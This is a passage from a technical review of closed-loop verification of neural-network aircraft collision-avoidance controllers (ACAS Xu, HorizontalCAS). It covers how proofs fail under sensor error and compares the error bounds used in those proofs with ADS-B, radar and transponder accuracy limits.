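The proof fails just below that range. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was unsafe, and using smaller cells led to a counterexample in the original networks, with the ownship at 964.1 ft/s and the intruder at 1,198 ft/s. The aircraft start 75 seconds from losing vertical separation and are 498.5 ft apart horizontally when they lose it. That is only 1.5 ft inside the 500 ft limit for an NMAC, so this case is much less alarming than the tail chase. At the same ownship speeds, the rounded system was safe when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude.

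Bak and Tran also tried the two speeds from the HorizontalCAS proof, 200 and 185 ft/s. The rounded prototype networks passed, and the verification took 60.6 seconds. The same networks can therefore be safe at one pair of speeds and cause a collision at another.

All of these proofs check for an NMAC only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, get 2,400 ft closer in that time, so one could cross the 1,000 ft wide NMAC circle between checks. If the search missed an NMAC this way, it would probably find a similar encounter that started a fraction of a second earlier or later, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the starting sets could fix this. The problem doesn't affect HorizontalCAS, because the aircraft get at most 385 ft closer each second and the guaranteed separation is 1,046 ft.

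### What random simulation misses

To compare their search with ordinary testing, Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions, and repeated this 100 times. They did this both for aircraft at the same altitude and for aircraft converging vertically.

| | Same altitude | Converging vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average NMACs per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
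| Fastest ownship in any simulated NMAC | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC found by the search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

A batch of 1.5 million simulations finds an average of 0.07 NMACs, so it has about a 93 per cent chance of finding none. The simulations also missed NMACs with slow intruders. The slowest intruder in the same-altitude NMACs they found flew at 928 ft/s, compared with 390 ft/s in the NMACs that the search found.

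These rates don't measure how often the networks would fail in service, because the simulations drew every speed and angle uniformly from its range, regardless of how often aircraft fly that way. Earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues used more realistic encounters but included sensor noise, so either the noise or the networks could have caused an NMAC. With perfect sensors, the only possible causes are the networks and the limits of the aircraft.

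*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) turned the problem into a public benchmark of eight tests. The easiest varies only the intruder's starting position, and the hardest varies everything. Sheikhi and Bak believed fully verifying the hardest test was beyond the tools of the time. Bak and Tran's rounding makes the problem easier, but it changes the controller and may not work for systems with more inputs.

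Sheikhi and Bak ran a million simulations of each test. In the hardest test, with both aircraft at the same altitude, a straight-flying intruder led to about 8 NMACs. When the intruder turned constantly at one of the four advisory rates, the number rose to between 411 and 599. Assuming that the intruder flies straight is therefore very favourable to the networks. The paper labels its NMAC rates both as percentages and as counts per million, but they must be percentages, because some are fractions and a count can't be.

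The benchmark also proposes variants with imperfect information and control. One adds an error of 100 ft to each aircraft's measured position, another lets turn rates vary by 0.2 degrees per second, and a third delays each advisory by up to a quarter of a second. Sheikhi and Bak published no results for these variants.

### Does the rounding prove tolerance of sensor error?

In Bak and Tran's rounded system, the network almost never receives the exact state. With cells of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, rounding to the middle of a cell can change each position coordinate by up to 125 ft, each speed by up to 25 ft/s and the heading by up to 0.75 degrees. Safety under this rounding does not by itself show that the system tolerates sensor errors of the same size, even for an ownship above 1,000 ft/s.

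The conclusion doesn't follow, because rounding always changes a given state in the same way. Take a single position coordinate and the cell from 0 to 250 ft:

| True position | Rounded system uses | Sensor with an error of up to 125 ft could report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ft | 125 ft | −115 to 135 ft |
| 125 ft | 125 ft | 0 to 250 ft |
| 240 ft | 125 ft | 115 to 365 ft |

At a true position of 240 ft, the proof covers only the advisory the network gives for 125 ft. A sensor might report 300 ft, which the system would round to 375 ft, the middle of the next cell. The network may give a different advisory for 375 ft, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

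If $r(s)$ is the rounded version of state $s$, the proof covers only the single error $e = r(s) - s$ in each state, while tolerance of sensor error requires safety for every $e$ up to the limit. Rounding also gives the same result each time the aircraft return to a state. Both speeds are constant, so the network receives the same two rounded speeds throughout the encounter, whereas a tracker's estimates can be too high one second and too low the next.

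The proof does apply to sensor errors that never move a measurement into another cell. But a true position of 249 ft leaves room for an error of less than 1 ft in one direction, and some states lie even closer to an edge, so no single error limit above zero works for every state.

The backward search could be adapted to handle sensor error. In step 3, it would have to keep a state if any measurement within the error limit could produce the advisory that leads to the collision. With errors of up to half a cell, each of the five rounded quantities could be measured in its true cell or in the next one on either side, so the program would run the network on up to $3^5 = 243$ rounded states instead of one. The search would keep more states at each step and follow more paths, so it would be more likely to find one that leads to an NMAC.

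## What happens to the proof when every measurement may be wrong?

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer found that the HorizontalCAS proof failed when they allowed a position error of up to 5 per cent of the range. There still seems to be no published closed-loop proof that allows errors in both position and velocity for an aircraft-avoidance network. The cell-by-cell method needs only one change to include measurement error, but it then has to follow many more sequences of advisories.

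### Enlarging the cell

With perfect sensors, the network always receives a state from the marked cell that contains the true state, but sensor error can put the received state outside that cell. The analysis must therefore collect advisories from a larger box, while still computing the aircraft's motion from the original cell.

Let $E_c$ be the set of errors that the sensor could make when the true state is in cell $c$. The possible measurements form an enlarged cell:

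$$c \oplus E_c = \{\, s + e \;:\; s \in c,\; e \in E_c \,\}$$

Let $N_p$ be the network for previous advisory $p$ and the current countdown. The advisories that it could give are

$$A_{c,p} = \{\, N_p(z) \;:\; z \in c \oplus E_c \,\}$$

Finally, let $F_a(c)$ be a box that contains every state the pair could reach one second after receiving advisory $a$ in cell $c$. If $M_t$ is the set of marked cells at time $t$, each with its previous advisory, the next set is

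$$M_{t+1} = \{\, (c', a) \;:\; c' \cap F_a(c) \neq \varnothing \text{ for some } (c,p) \in M_t,\; a \in A_{c,p} \,\}$$

together with the cells at the edge of sensor range. The error changes $A_{c,p}$ but not $F_a(c)$, because a wrong measurement doesn't move either aircraft. If the analysis enlarged the marked cells themselves, it would add the error again every second.

In the earlier example, the cell places the intruder 4,000 to 4,100 ft ahead and 0 to 100 ft to the right. Its centre is about 4,050 ft away, so a 5 per cent error is about 200 ft. The enlarged cell extends from about 3,800 to 4,300 ft ahead, and from 200 ft on the left to 300 ft on the right. It covers about 25 times the original area, and an intruder on the right can appear on the left.

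To see why the method is sound, suppose an encounter with errors inside the limit is in state $s_t$, in a marked cell $c$ with previous advisory $p$. The measurement $s_t + e_t$ lies in the enlarged cell, so the network's advisory $a$ belongs to $A_{c,p}$. One second later the true state lies in $F_a(c)$, and the analysis has marked every cell that this box touches, so the encounter is still in a marked cell. Every possible starting state is in a marked cell, so the same argument applies at every later second. If no marked cell contains an NMAC, no such encounter can reach one.

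### What a limit on error covers

This argument does not depend on how the error at one second relates to the error at the next. A successful proof would therefore cover a constant bias, a slow drift, a filter that lags behind a turn, and an attacker who shifts the measured position, as long as the total error stays within the limit. It would also have to cover an error that jumps from one extreme to the other every second, which a real tracker would largely smooth out, so it is harder to obtain than a proof for realistic errors alone.

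The proof does not cover an encounter if even one measurement error exceeds the limit. It also does not cover lost tracks, because there is no measured position to enlarge, or false tracks, because the reported intruder has no true position.

A proof that allows for measurement error covers delay only partly. An old measurement can be treated as a wrong one, but the error can be large. In a head-on HorizontalCAS encounter, the aircraft get 385 ft closer each second, so a position that is one second old gives a range within 5 per cent of the true value only when the aircraft are more than about 7,700 ft apart.

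### The 5 per cent experiment

Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged each cell in $x$ and $y$ by 5 per cent of the range to its centre. This allowed an error of 50 ft at a range of 1,000 ft and 500 ft at 10,000 ft. For an intruder straight ahead, a sideways error of 5 per cent shifts the bearing by about 3 degrees. They included no error in the relative heading, either speed or the countdown to loss of vertical separation.

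ReluVal, the tool that finds the possible advisories in each cell, took about 100 times as long as before. In a larger cell, more of the network's hidden units switch between zero and a positive value, so the calculated limits on the scores are looser and ReluVal must split the cell more often. The original calculation took 227 CPU-hours, so if the researchers used the same grid, this one took more than 20,000.

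The analysis didn't prove safety under sensor error, although the paper's introduction says that both pilot delay and sensor error can be "incorporated into the reachability framework and proven safe". The experiments do support this for pilot delay in VerticalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer report only the 5 per cent error limit, so it is unclear whether a proof would succeed at 1 or 2 per cent.

### How reversals defeat the proof

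Suppose the intruder is almost directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, so that the network scores the two strong turns almost equally. The analysis then fails as follows:

1. The enlarged cell includes positions on both sides of the boundary between strong left and strong right, so the analysis has to follow both turns.
2. After the strong left turn, it marks the next cells with strong left as the previous advisory. The network for that case was trained on scores that penalise reversals, which should favour continuing left.
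3. Julian and Kochenderfer found that many enlarged cells still allow both strong turns, whatever the previous advisory. The analysis therefore has to follow a reversal to strong right.
4. The same thing can happen every second until the aircraft meet.

The effect on the ownship's path is large. Suppose the intruder starts 4,050 ft directly ahead, both aircraft fly at the HorizontalCAS speeds, and strong turns are 3.5 degrees per second. The aircraft meet after about 10.5 seconds.

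| What the ownship does | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| Strong left throughout | about 660 ft |
| Strong left and strong right on alternate seconds | about 60 ft |
| Strong left for three seconds, then strong right | under 20 ft |

When the turns alternate, the ownship's heading stays within 3.5 degrees of its original course. The permitted error shrinks as the aircraft approach each other, but too late to help. When they are 1,000 ft apart, the error is at most 50 ft, but less than three seconds remain, and a strong turn moves the ownship only about 40 ft sideways in that time.

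This failure doesn't show that HorizontalCAS is unsafe with a 5 per cent error, because Julian and Kochenderfer didn't produce a specific flight, with a measurement error for each second, that ends in an NMAC.

### Would a limit on reversals help?

Julian and Kochenderfer suggest either a heavier penalty for reversals in the score table or a rule outside the network that prevents repeated reversals. The rule worked when they tested it on VerticalCAS with late pilot responses. They report no test of either remedy with sensor error, and there seems to be no later test.

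The last row of the table shows why a limit of one reversal might not be enough. A single reversal after three seconds brings the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the result is worse than with constant alternation. If the rule then blocks a second reversal, the system can't correct the mistake.

A proof would also have to show that measurement errors can't trigger a reversal at such a bad moment. There is some reason to expect that they can't. After three seconds of strong left, the ownship would pass about 330 ft from the intruder even if it stopped turning. The range is then about 2,900 ft, so the permitted error is only about 145 ft in each direction. A network whose turn depended on which side the intruder would pass should therefore continue left. The analysis would have to check whether the HorizontalCAS networks do so in every such cell.

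A heavier penalty has a similar drawback. It makes the system keep to its first turn, which helps if the error changes from second to second. But if the first measurement puts the intruder on the wrong side, the system takes longer to correct the turn when better measurements arrive.

The analysis could also assume that the error can't change quickly. It would then have to include the current error in the state, so that an intruder measured 200 ft too far left couldn't appear 200 ft too far right one second later. This adds two variables, one for each position coordinate. Dividing the range of each into ten intervals would multiply the number of cells by 100.

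### The smallest error that leads to a collision

A different approach starts from a collision and calculates how large the measurement errors must have been to cause it. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to the prototype networks, keeping speeds fixed and allowing errors in range, bearing and relative heading.

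Their program works backwards from one collision state:

1. For each of the five advisories, calculate where the aircraft would have been one second earlier.
2. Find the smallest measurement error that would have made the network give that advisory. This is zero if the network gives it anyway.
3. Continue from the state that needs the smallest error so far.
4. Stop at a state from which the encounter could have begun safely. The researchers required two clear-of-conflict advisories in a row.

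For step 2, the program uses nnenum to check whether any error up to a given size would produce the required advisory. The program repeats this check with larger and smaller sizes until it finds the smallest error that would produce it, to within 0.01 per cent of the input's range.

The size of a path is its largest error at any one second. If one branch requires an error of 0.4 per cent and another requires 2 per cent, the program explores everything reachable with errors of up to 0.4 per cent before it tries the 2 per cent branch. The first complete path it finds therefore has the smallest possible maximum error for that collision state.

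The smallest error that Krish and colleagues found to lead to a collision was 0.63 per cent of each input's full range. This is about 380 ft in range, which spans 60,760 ft, and about 2.3 degrees in bearing and heading, which each span 360 degrees. Bearing was the most sensitive of the three inputs, and an error in bearing alone had to reach about 5 degrees to cause a collision.

The 5 per cent in Julian and Kochenderfer's experiment was a share of the current distance, so it isn't comparable with the 0.63 per cent here. At 4,050 ft, they allowed an error of about 200 ft in each coordinate. At the same distance, Krish and colleagues allow almost twice that error in range, plus an error in heading.

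These results are stronger evidence of danger than a failed proof, because each one consists of an actual flight and the measurement errors that cause it. They show that fairly small errors can make the prototype networks steer an aircraft into an NMAC that would not have happened with perfect sensors. But a single second of error was never enough, and most of the flights needed errors in more than three-quarters of the seconds. The largest errors tended to come close to the collision.

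The results are weaker as evidence of safety. Each guarantee applies to only one collision state, which is one position on the 500 ft circle around the intruder and one heading. The search covered a sample of these states, and a smaller error might be enough to reach a state between two samples. The results show that the networks can't tolerate every error of 0.63 per cent at those speeds, but they don't prove that the networks can tolerate every error of 0.6 per cent.

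### Gaussian noise and reachable sets

*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, combines nnenum with Verse, a program that calculates how a set of aircraft states spreads over time. nnenum finds the advisories the ACAS Xu networks could give, and Verse applies them to the aircraft's motion. The paper describes Gaussian noise on the intruder's measured position, which might suggest a proof that allows for sensor error.

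The published equations don't support that reading. If $S_t$ is the set of states at time $t$, the calculation is

$$S_{t+1} = f_{\text{Verse}}\big(S_t,\; f_{\text{nnenum}}(f_{\text{NN}}(S_t))\big)$$

The network receives the states in $S_t$ with no error added. The accompanying text says that the calculated sets account for sensor noise, but the paper gives neither a variance nor a cutoff for that noise. Without a cutoff, the enlarged set of measurements would cover every position.

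Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested two encounters with constant speeds, in which the ownship could start anywhere along a 2,000 ft line.

| | First encounter | Second encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship speed | 148 ft/s | 690 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 579 ft/s | 1,147 ft/s |
| Duration | 96 s | 100 s |
| Calculated paths that cross the intruder's path | none | about half |

They conclude that the first encounter is safe and that the second is safe from only some starting positions. However, checking whether an aircraft crosses the intruder's path is different from checking for an NMAC. Two aircraft can cross the same point at different times without danger, or pass 400 ft apart without their paths crossing.

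Verse also uses simulated flights to estimate how quickly nearby paths spread apart. The resulting guarantee is statistical, so it could fail with some small probability even if the sensors were perfect.

### Errors in velocity and timing

HorizontalCAS has no speed inputs, but an error in the intruder's velocity can still make the measured heading wrong. If the intruder flies at 185 ft/s and the tracker's velocity estimate is off by 20 ft/s perpendicular to its path, the heading is off by about 6 degrees. An enlarged cell would then span 13 of the grid's one-degree slices instead of one.

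Julian and Kochenderfer assume that positions can be wrong but headings are exact. This assumption fits ADS-B, which reports velocity separately, better than it fits transponder replies, where heading is inferred from position and a changing position error distorts both.

The prototype networks take both speeds as inputs, so including speed errors would mean enlarging each cell in all five dimensions. A useful proof would also have to cover a range of true speeds.

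If the measured countdown $\tau$ may be wrong, the analysis would have to collect advisories from every network that the measured value could select. If the true countdown is 16 seconds and the error is up to 4 seconds, these are the HorizontalCAS networks for 10, 15 and 20 seconds.

| Quantity with an error | How the analysis would include it | Closed-loop results for an avoidance network |
|---|---|---|
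| Position | enlarge the cell in $x$ and $y$ | Julian and Kochenderfer: no proof at 5 per cent; Krish and colleagues: smallest harmful error for individual collision states |
| Relative heading | enlarge the cell in $\psi$ | Krish and colleagues, as above |
| Aircraft speeds | enlarge the cell in both speeds | apparently none |
| Countdown $\tau$ | include every network that the measured $\tau$ could select | apparently none |

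Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft does vary both speeds, but it assumes perfect sensors.

### The Hamilton–Jacobi method

Marking whole cells causes much of the difficulty in the cell-by-cell method. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids this by calculating a safety value for each state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) adapts this method to controllers that receive a wrong state.

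Let $x$ be the full state, $\pi$ the controller, $e$ the measurement error and $d$ any disturbance to the motion, such as wind. The system moves according to

$$\dot{x} = f\big(x,\; \pi(x+e),\; d\big)$$

The method needs a function $l(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For collision avoidance, this could be the horizontal distance minus 500 ft. The value $V(x,t)$ is the lowest $l$ the system could reach between time $t$ and the end of the analysis, under the worst errors and disturbances within their limits. If $V$ is positive, the state is safe for that period.

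At the end of the period $V$ equals $l$, and a computer works backwards on a grid to solve

$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_{d,\,e}\; \nabla V \cdot f\big(x, \pi(x+e), d\big),\;\; l(x) - V \Big\} = 0$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ points towards safer states, so the inner minimum corresponds to the error and disturbance that push the system towards danger fastest. The second term keeps $V$ from rising above $l$, so a state that is already dangerous can't be given a safe value.

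Finding the worst error exactly is difficult if the controller is a large neural network. In that case, Lin and colleagues use a verification tool to calculate every control the network might output for measurements within the error limit, then assume it outputs the worst one. This serves the same purpose as collecting advisories from an enlarged cell, and it also keeps the result conservative.

The method was tested on two systems, neither of which avoids other aircraft. In the first, an aircraft taxis along a runway, using a camera to estimate its position and heading. The analysis found the starting state safe for error limits that covered up to 99.68 per cent of the errors in a set of test images. In the second, a neural network steers a rover around obstacles in the dark. The error limit grows with time since the rover last turned on its headlights, and the analysis calculates how long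 the lights can safely stay off. A similar limit could represent the growing uncertainty in an aircraft's track when reports stop arriving.

Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0 on a simplified version of the rover problem. NNV 2.0 is a later version of one of the tools that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used on the prototype networks. NNV's region of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as the one from Lin and colleagues' method after half a second, and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. Reducing this over-approximation might help with HorizontalCAS, where small enlargements build up over a much longer encounter.

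With fixed speeds, HorizontalCAS has three continuous position and heading variables, the same number as the rover. It also has a countdown and a previous advisory, and each advisory lasts a full second, so the method would need some adaptation. The prototype networks would be much harder to verify because they have two extra speed variables.

### Other closed-loop methods from 2026

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes a model of the sensor in the closed loop. The controller receives $h(s,\xi)$, where $s$ is the true state and $\xi$ represents conditions such as lighting. According to the paper, verification research has concentrated on the special case $h(s,\xi)=s$, in which the controller receives the exact state. A bounded measurement error $\xi$ would be another simple case, with $h(s,\xi)=s+\xi$.

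Their sensor is a camera, which they replace with a neural network that generates images. On an emergency braking problem, their method determined for every part of the state space whether the car was safe, whereas the best earlier tool left 38 per cent undecided. With colour images, their method resolved more than 80 per cent of the state space. They also modelled the camera of a taxiing aircraft, but didn't test a network that avoids other aircraft.

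*Closing the Loop*, by the same researchers (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), addresses over-approximation. Their program, CLIPPER, analyzes several time steps together and preserves the relationships between them, instead of enclosing the states in a new box after each step. This could rule out some of the impossible sequences that arise when an analysis treats each second separately. CLIPPER also splits the problem further where the calculated limits are too loose. But its model adds disturbances only to the motion and gives the controller the exact state, so it would need a sensor model to address measurement error.

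## How do real ADS-B, radar and tracking errors compare with the errors the proofs allow?

When two aircraft are less than a nautical mile apart, an ADS-B position that just meets the US rules can have a larger error than the 5 per cent that Julian and Kochenderfer modelled. The rules also allow a velocity error more than twice the speed difference in the HorizontalCAS proof. Airborne radar errors are roughly the size of those in the 5 per cent model, while transponder bearing errors are several times larger.

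### What ADS-B messages report about their own quality

An aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B also broadcasts several codes that describe the quality of its data. The US sets minimum values in section 91.227 of its federal aviation regulations, which appears online as eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*. As of July 2026, they are:

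| Code | What it describes | US limit |
|---|---|---|
| NACp (navigation accuracy category for position) | ordinary position error | under 0.05 nautical miles (304 ft) |
| NACv (navigation accuracy category for velocity) | ordinary velocity error | under 10 m/s (33 ft/s) |
| NIC (navigation integrity category) | a containment radius around the reported position | under 0.2 nautical miles (1,215 ft) |
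| SIL (source integrity level) | probability that the true position is outside that radius | at most 1 in 10 million, per flight hour or per sample |
| SDA (system design assurance) | probability that a malfunction makes the aircraft send false or misleading information | at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

The regulation doesn't specify how often an error may exceed the first two limits. Under the industry definition, the true value lies within the stated accuracy with 95 per cent probability, as quoted in the NASA simulation study *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Minimum Operational Performance Standards End-to-End Verification and Validation (E2-V2)* (Ghatas, Jack and colleagues, 2017).

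A 95 per cent figure is not a limit. If position errors follow a bell curve of equal width in every direction, the probability of an error larger than $r$ feet is

$$P(\text{error} > r) = 0.05^{\,(r/304)^2}$$

This gives about 1 in 3,300 for 500 ft, the NMAC radius. For the containment radius of 1,215 ft, it gives about 1 in $10^{21}$, far below the 1 in 10 million that the rule allows. That allowance is therefore mainly for faults, such as a satellite transmitting bad data, rather than ordinary noise.

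The containment radius is closer to the bounded error that a proof needs, but it isn't an absolute limit either. The SIL figure allows some positions to fall outside the radius, and the SDA figure allows onboard malfunctions to produce false data 100 times as often per flight hour.

The codes can also be out of date. An aircraft has up to 12 seconds to broadcast a change in NIC and up to 10 seconds to broadcast a change in the other codes. According to FAA guidance for installers (2015), a satellite receiver needs part of this time to detect and exclude a faulty satellite. Meanwhile, the aircraft may broadcast a faulty position with a good NIC. In 12 seconds, two aircraft flying straight at each other at the HorizontalCAS speeds get 4,620 ft closer.

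### Position errors at long and short range

The modelled 5 per cent error shrinks as the aircraft approach each other, but the ADS-B limit stays the same. When the aircraft are 20,000 ft apart, the modelled error is 1,000 ft, more than three times the ADS-B limit. When they are 1,000 ft apart, it is 50 ft, about a sixth of the limit. The two are equal at one nautical mile (6,076 ft), about 16 seconds before a head-on HorizontalCAS encounter ends.

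That calculation assumes the ownship knows its own position perfectly. If its satellite position also just meets the rule, and the two errors are independent, the 95 per cent radius for the relative position grows to about 430 ft. The modelled error is then smaller than this radius when the aircraft are within about 8,600 ft of each other. With no ownship error, the 5 per cent model covers the intruder's containment radius only beyond 24,300 ft, or four nautical miles.

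The containment radius is also larger than the 1,046 ft separation that Julian and Kochenderfer proved assuming perfect sensors. An intruder could be at the ownship's position while its reported position was more than 1,046 ft away, even if every quality code met the rule.

Most aircraft positions from satellite navigation are much more accurate than the law requires. Wu and Lee (2020), in *Impact of Airborne Radar Uncertainties on Detect-and-Avoid Systems' Performance*, describe horizontal ADS-B data as highly accurate for keeping unmanned aircraft clear of traffic. But a proof that assumes typical accuracy doesn't cover an aircraft whose position data only just meets the legal minimum.

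For the prototype networks, the smallest error limit at which Krish and colleagues found a collision was about 380 ft in range and 2.3 degrees in bearing and heading. A sideways error of 304 ft, the ADS-B figure, shifts the bearing by more than 2.3 degrees when the intruder is within about 7,600 ft. But the 380 ft range limit is larger than the ADS-B figure, so these collisions don't show that an intruder with compliant ADS-B would cause one.

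### Errors that last for a whole encounter

Ghatas and colleagues model satellite position errors as a process with a correlation time of 300 seconds, in which the correlation between errors $t$ seconds apart is $e^{-t/300}$, or 0.90 after 30 seconds. A large error therefore tends to persist. In roughly one encounter in 20, the error exceeds the 95 per cent figure for most of the encounter, and averaging several reports hardly reduces it.

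A slow error also has an advantage. If the reported position is always offset from the true one by the same distance in the same compass direction, the intruder's reported path has exactly the same shape as its real path. HorizontalCAS then behaves as it would with perfect sensors and an intruder flying the reported path. The perfect-sensor proof shows that the reported intruder stays at least 1,046 ft away, so the real one stays at least 500 ft away if the offset is no more than 546 ft.

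This follows from Julian and Kochenderfer's proof only under its other assumptions, including exact speeds, headings and turn rates. Real offsets drift, typically by about 54 ft per coordinate in 30 seconds if the model that Ghatas and colleagues use is scaled to the 304 ft limit. The intruder then appears to fly about 2 ft/s faster or slower than it does, and the HorizontalCAS proof covers only one speed. The argument still suggests that a proof might succeed for errors that change slowly. The 5 per cent experiment, which did not succeed, let the error change completely every second.

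Delay adds to the position error. NACp describes the error at the time the reported position applies to, but the aircraft may send the message up to 0.6 seconds later without correcting for the delay. The total delay from measurement to transmission may be up to 2 seconds, and the aircraft must extrapolate its position to compensate for any delay beyond 0.6 seconds.

An uncorrected delay of 0.6 seconds puts the reported position 111 ft behind an intruder flying at 185 ft/s. At 1,200 ft/s, the top speed in the prototype networks' training range, the error is 720 ft. According to the FAA, the committee that wrote the equipment standard recommended a limit of 0.4 seconds to support future systems that use ADS-B on board other aircraft.

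### Is the intruder flying at the speed in the proof?

The HorizontalCAS proof fixes the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s, a difference of 15 ft/s. An ADS-B velocity that just meets the rule's accuracy requirement can be wrong by 33 ft/s, more than twice that difference, and still be within the 95 per cent bound. Within that bound, an intruder that reports 185 ft/s could be flying at any speed from 152 to 218 ft/s.

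That range includes 200 ft/s, the equal-speed case that Julian and Kochenderfer couldn't prove. It also includes speeds above the ownship's. A reported speed of 185 ft/s therefore doesn't establish that the encounter is in the proven case. A guarantee for every intruder with that reported speed would have to cover the whole range, which the cell-by-cell method can't do until the equal-speed problem is solved.

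If the 33 ft/s error points sideways, it changes the apparent heading of an intruder flying at 185 ft/s by about 10 degrees. The 5 per cent experiment allowed no heading error. Over 30 seconds, the same 33 ft/s error shifts the intruder's predicted position by almost 1,000 ft, about twice the NMAC radius.

A tracker can often estimate velocity more accurately by comparing successive positions, because a nearly constant offset cancels in the subtraction. With the slow drift described above, two positions 10 seconds apart give each velocity component with a standard deviation of about 3 ft/s. However, the regulation limits only the size of the position error, not how fast it may change. A proof that relied on slow drift would need a separate guarantee that the error changes slowly.

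### Airborne radar

Radar measures angles, so its sideways error grows with distance, as the modelled 5 per cent error does. Wu and Lee list the accuracy that the 2017 radar standard, RTCA's DO-366, requires, and the accuracy that one airborne radar achieved in a flight test:

| Measurement | Required: bias and random error | Flight test: bias and random error |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 49 ft and 69 ft | 18 ft and 33 ft |
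| Horizontal angle | 0.5° and 1.0° | 0° and 0.4° |
| Velocity | 0 and 6.6 ft/s | 0 and 6.6 ft/s |

Ghatas and colleagues use the same figures for the angle and treat the random part of the error as one standard deviation. The bias plus two standard deviations comes to 2.5 degrees, which gives a sideways position error of 4.4 per cent of the range. The 5 per cent model allows 2.9 degrees, so it covers about 99 per cent of angle measurements from a radar that just meets the standard. The model also covers the range error, also taken as the bias plus two standard deviations, when the range is more than about 3,700 ft.

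The model therefore describes a radar's position measurements reasonably well, but the analysis failed to prove safety with it. A more accurate radar would allow a smaller error bound. Two standard deviations in the flight test are 0.8 degrees, or 1.4 per cent of the range, so researchers could repeat the HorizontalCAS experiment with a bound of 1.5 per cent to see whether the proof succeeds.

The standard has changed since 2017. The FAA's *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025), a draft order for manufacturers, refers to a newer edition, DO-366B, from March 2025. It lists two classes of radar, B1 and B2, with additional features to support ACAS Xu.

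Wu and Lee also simulated more than 72,000 encounters to test how radar errors affect a different avoidance system, DAIDALUS, which is designed to keep other aircraft outside a cylinder around the ownship. The cylinder has a radius of 2,200 ft and extends 450 ft above and below the ownship. With perfect sensors, the system reduced intrusions to 7.3 per cent of the number without avoidance. The flight-test errors roughly doubled that share. Adding a safety margin that grows with the tracker's uncertainty brought it back below 10 per cent but caused more alerts.

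NMACs were too rare in these simulations to show a clear trend, except that the rate was lowest with perfect sensors. The results suggest that designers can recover much of the safety lost to radar error, but don't bound the worst case.

### Transponder bearings

For transponders, Ghatas and colleagues simulate a bearing error of 9 degrees RMS (root mean square, the same as the standard deviation when there is no bias) and cap the error at 27 degrees. For intruders more than 10 degrees above or below the ownship, the RMS error rises to 15 degrees and the cap to 45. An intruder descending from almost overhead is therefore harder to locate, and it was already the harder case in Irfan and colleagues' proofs.

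This table compares the sideways error that each sensor stays within about 95 per cent of the time with the error in the 5 per cent experiment. The radar figures use the accuracy that DO-366 requires, and the transponder figures use two standard deviations (18 degrees).

| Distance to intruder | 5 per cent model | ADS-B at the US limit | Radar | Transponder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 ft | 1,000 ft | 304 ft | 872 ft | 6,180 ft |
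| 10,000 ft | 500 ft | 304 ft | 436 ft | 3,090 ft |
| 5,000 ft | 250 ft | 304 ft | 218 ft | 1,545 ft |
| 1,000 ft | 50 ft | 304 ft | 44 ft | 309 ft |

These are errors in single measurements, and the tracker reduces them. If the errors were independent, averaging ten bearings would reduce a 9-degree error to 2.8 degrees, close to the 5 per cent model. But Katz and colleagues note that the errors are correlated over time. If each error had a correlation of 0.8 with the previous one, the average of ten bearings would still be off by about 6.6 degrees.

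Burgess (1995) evaluated whether bearings this poor could support turns in TCAS III, a planned version of TCAS with horizontal advisories. The evaluation included whether the system could monitor the separation between the aircraft during a turn.

### Tracker lag when the intruder turns

Even an accurate position sensor needs several reports to estimate heading, and the intruder may turn in the meantime. A simple tracker shows the trade-off. It fits a straight line through the last $n$ positions, measured one second apart. If each position has a sideways error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the estimated sideways velocity is

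$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

More reports reduce this error, but the line gives the heading at the middle of the period, so in a steady turn the estimate lags by $(n-1)/2$ seconds.

For an intruder 10,000 ft ahead, a radar with a random angular error of 1 degree gives a position error across the line of sight with a standard deviation ($\sigma$) of about 175 ft.

| Reports used | Heading error from noise (one standard deviation) | Heading lag in a turn of 3° per second |
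|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17° | 6° |
| 10 | 6° | 13.5° |
| 20 | 2° | 28.5° |

A Kalman filter weights the reports differently and can adapt when the intruder starts to turn, but the same trade-off applies. No choice in the table keeps both errors below 5 degrees.

The lag affects heading much more than position. With ten reports, the estimated position is only about 58 ft off, but the heading is off by 13.5 degrees. The 5 per cent experiment would cover the position error, which is well within 5 per cent of the range, but not the heading error. HorizontalCAS's basic proof avoids the problem by assuming that the intruder never turns.

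### Altitude in steps of 25 or 100 ft

Transponders report altitude in steps of 25 ft or 100 ft, depending on the type. The larger step equals the vertical separation that defines an NMAC. With 100 ft steps, an intruder descending at 10 ft/s appears level for ten seconds and then appears to drop 100 ft at once, so the tracker has to estimate a smooth descent from occasional jumps.

Any error in the estimated descent rate carries over to the countdown $\tau$ and can make HorizontalCAS run the wrong network.

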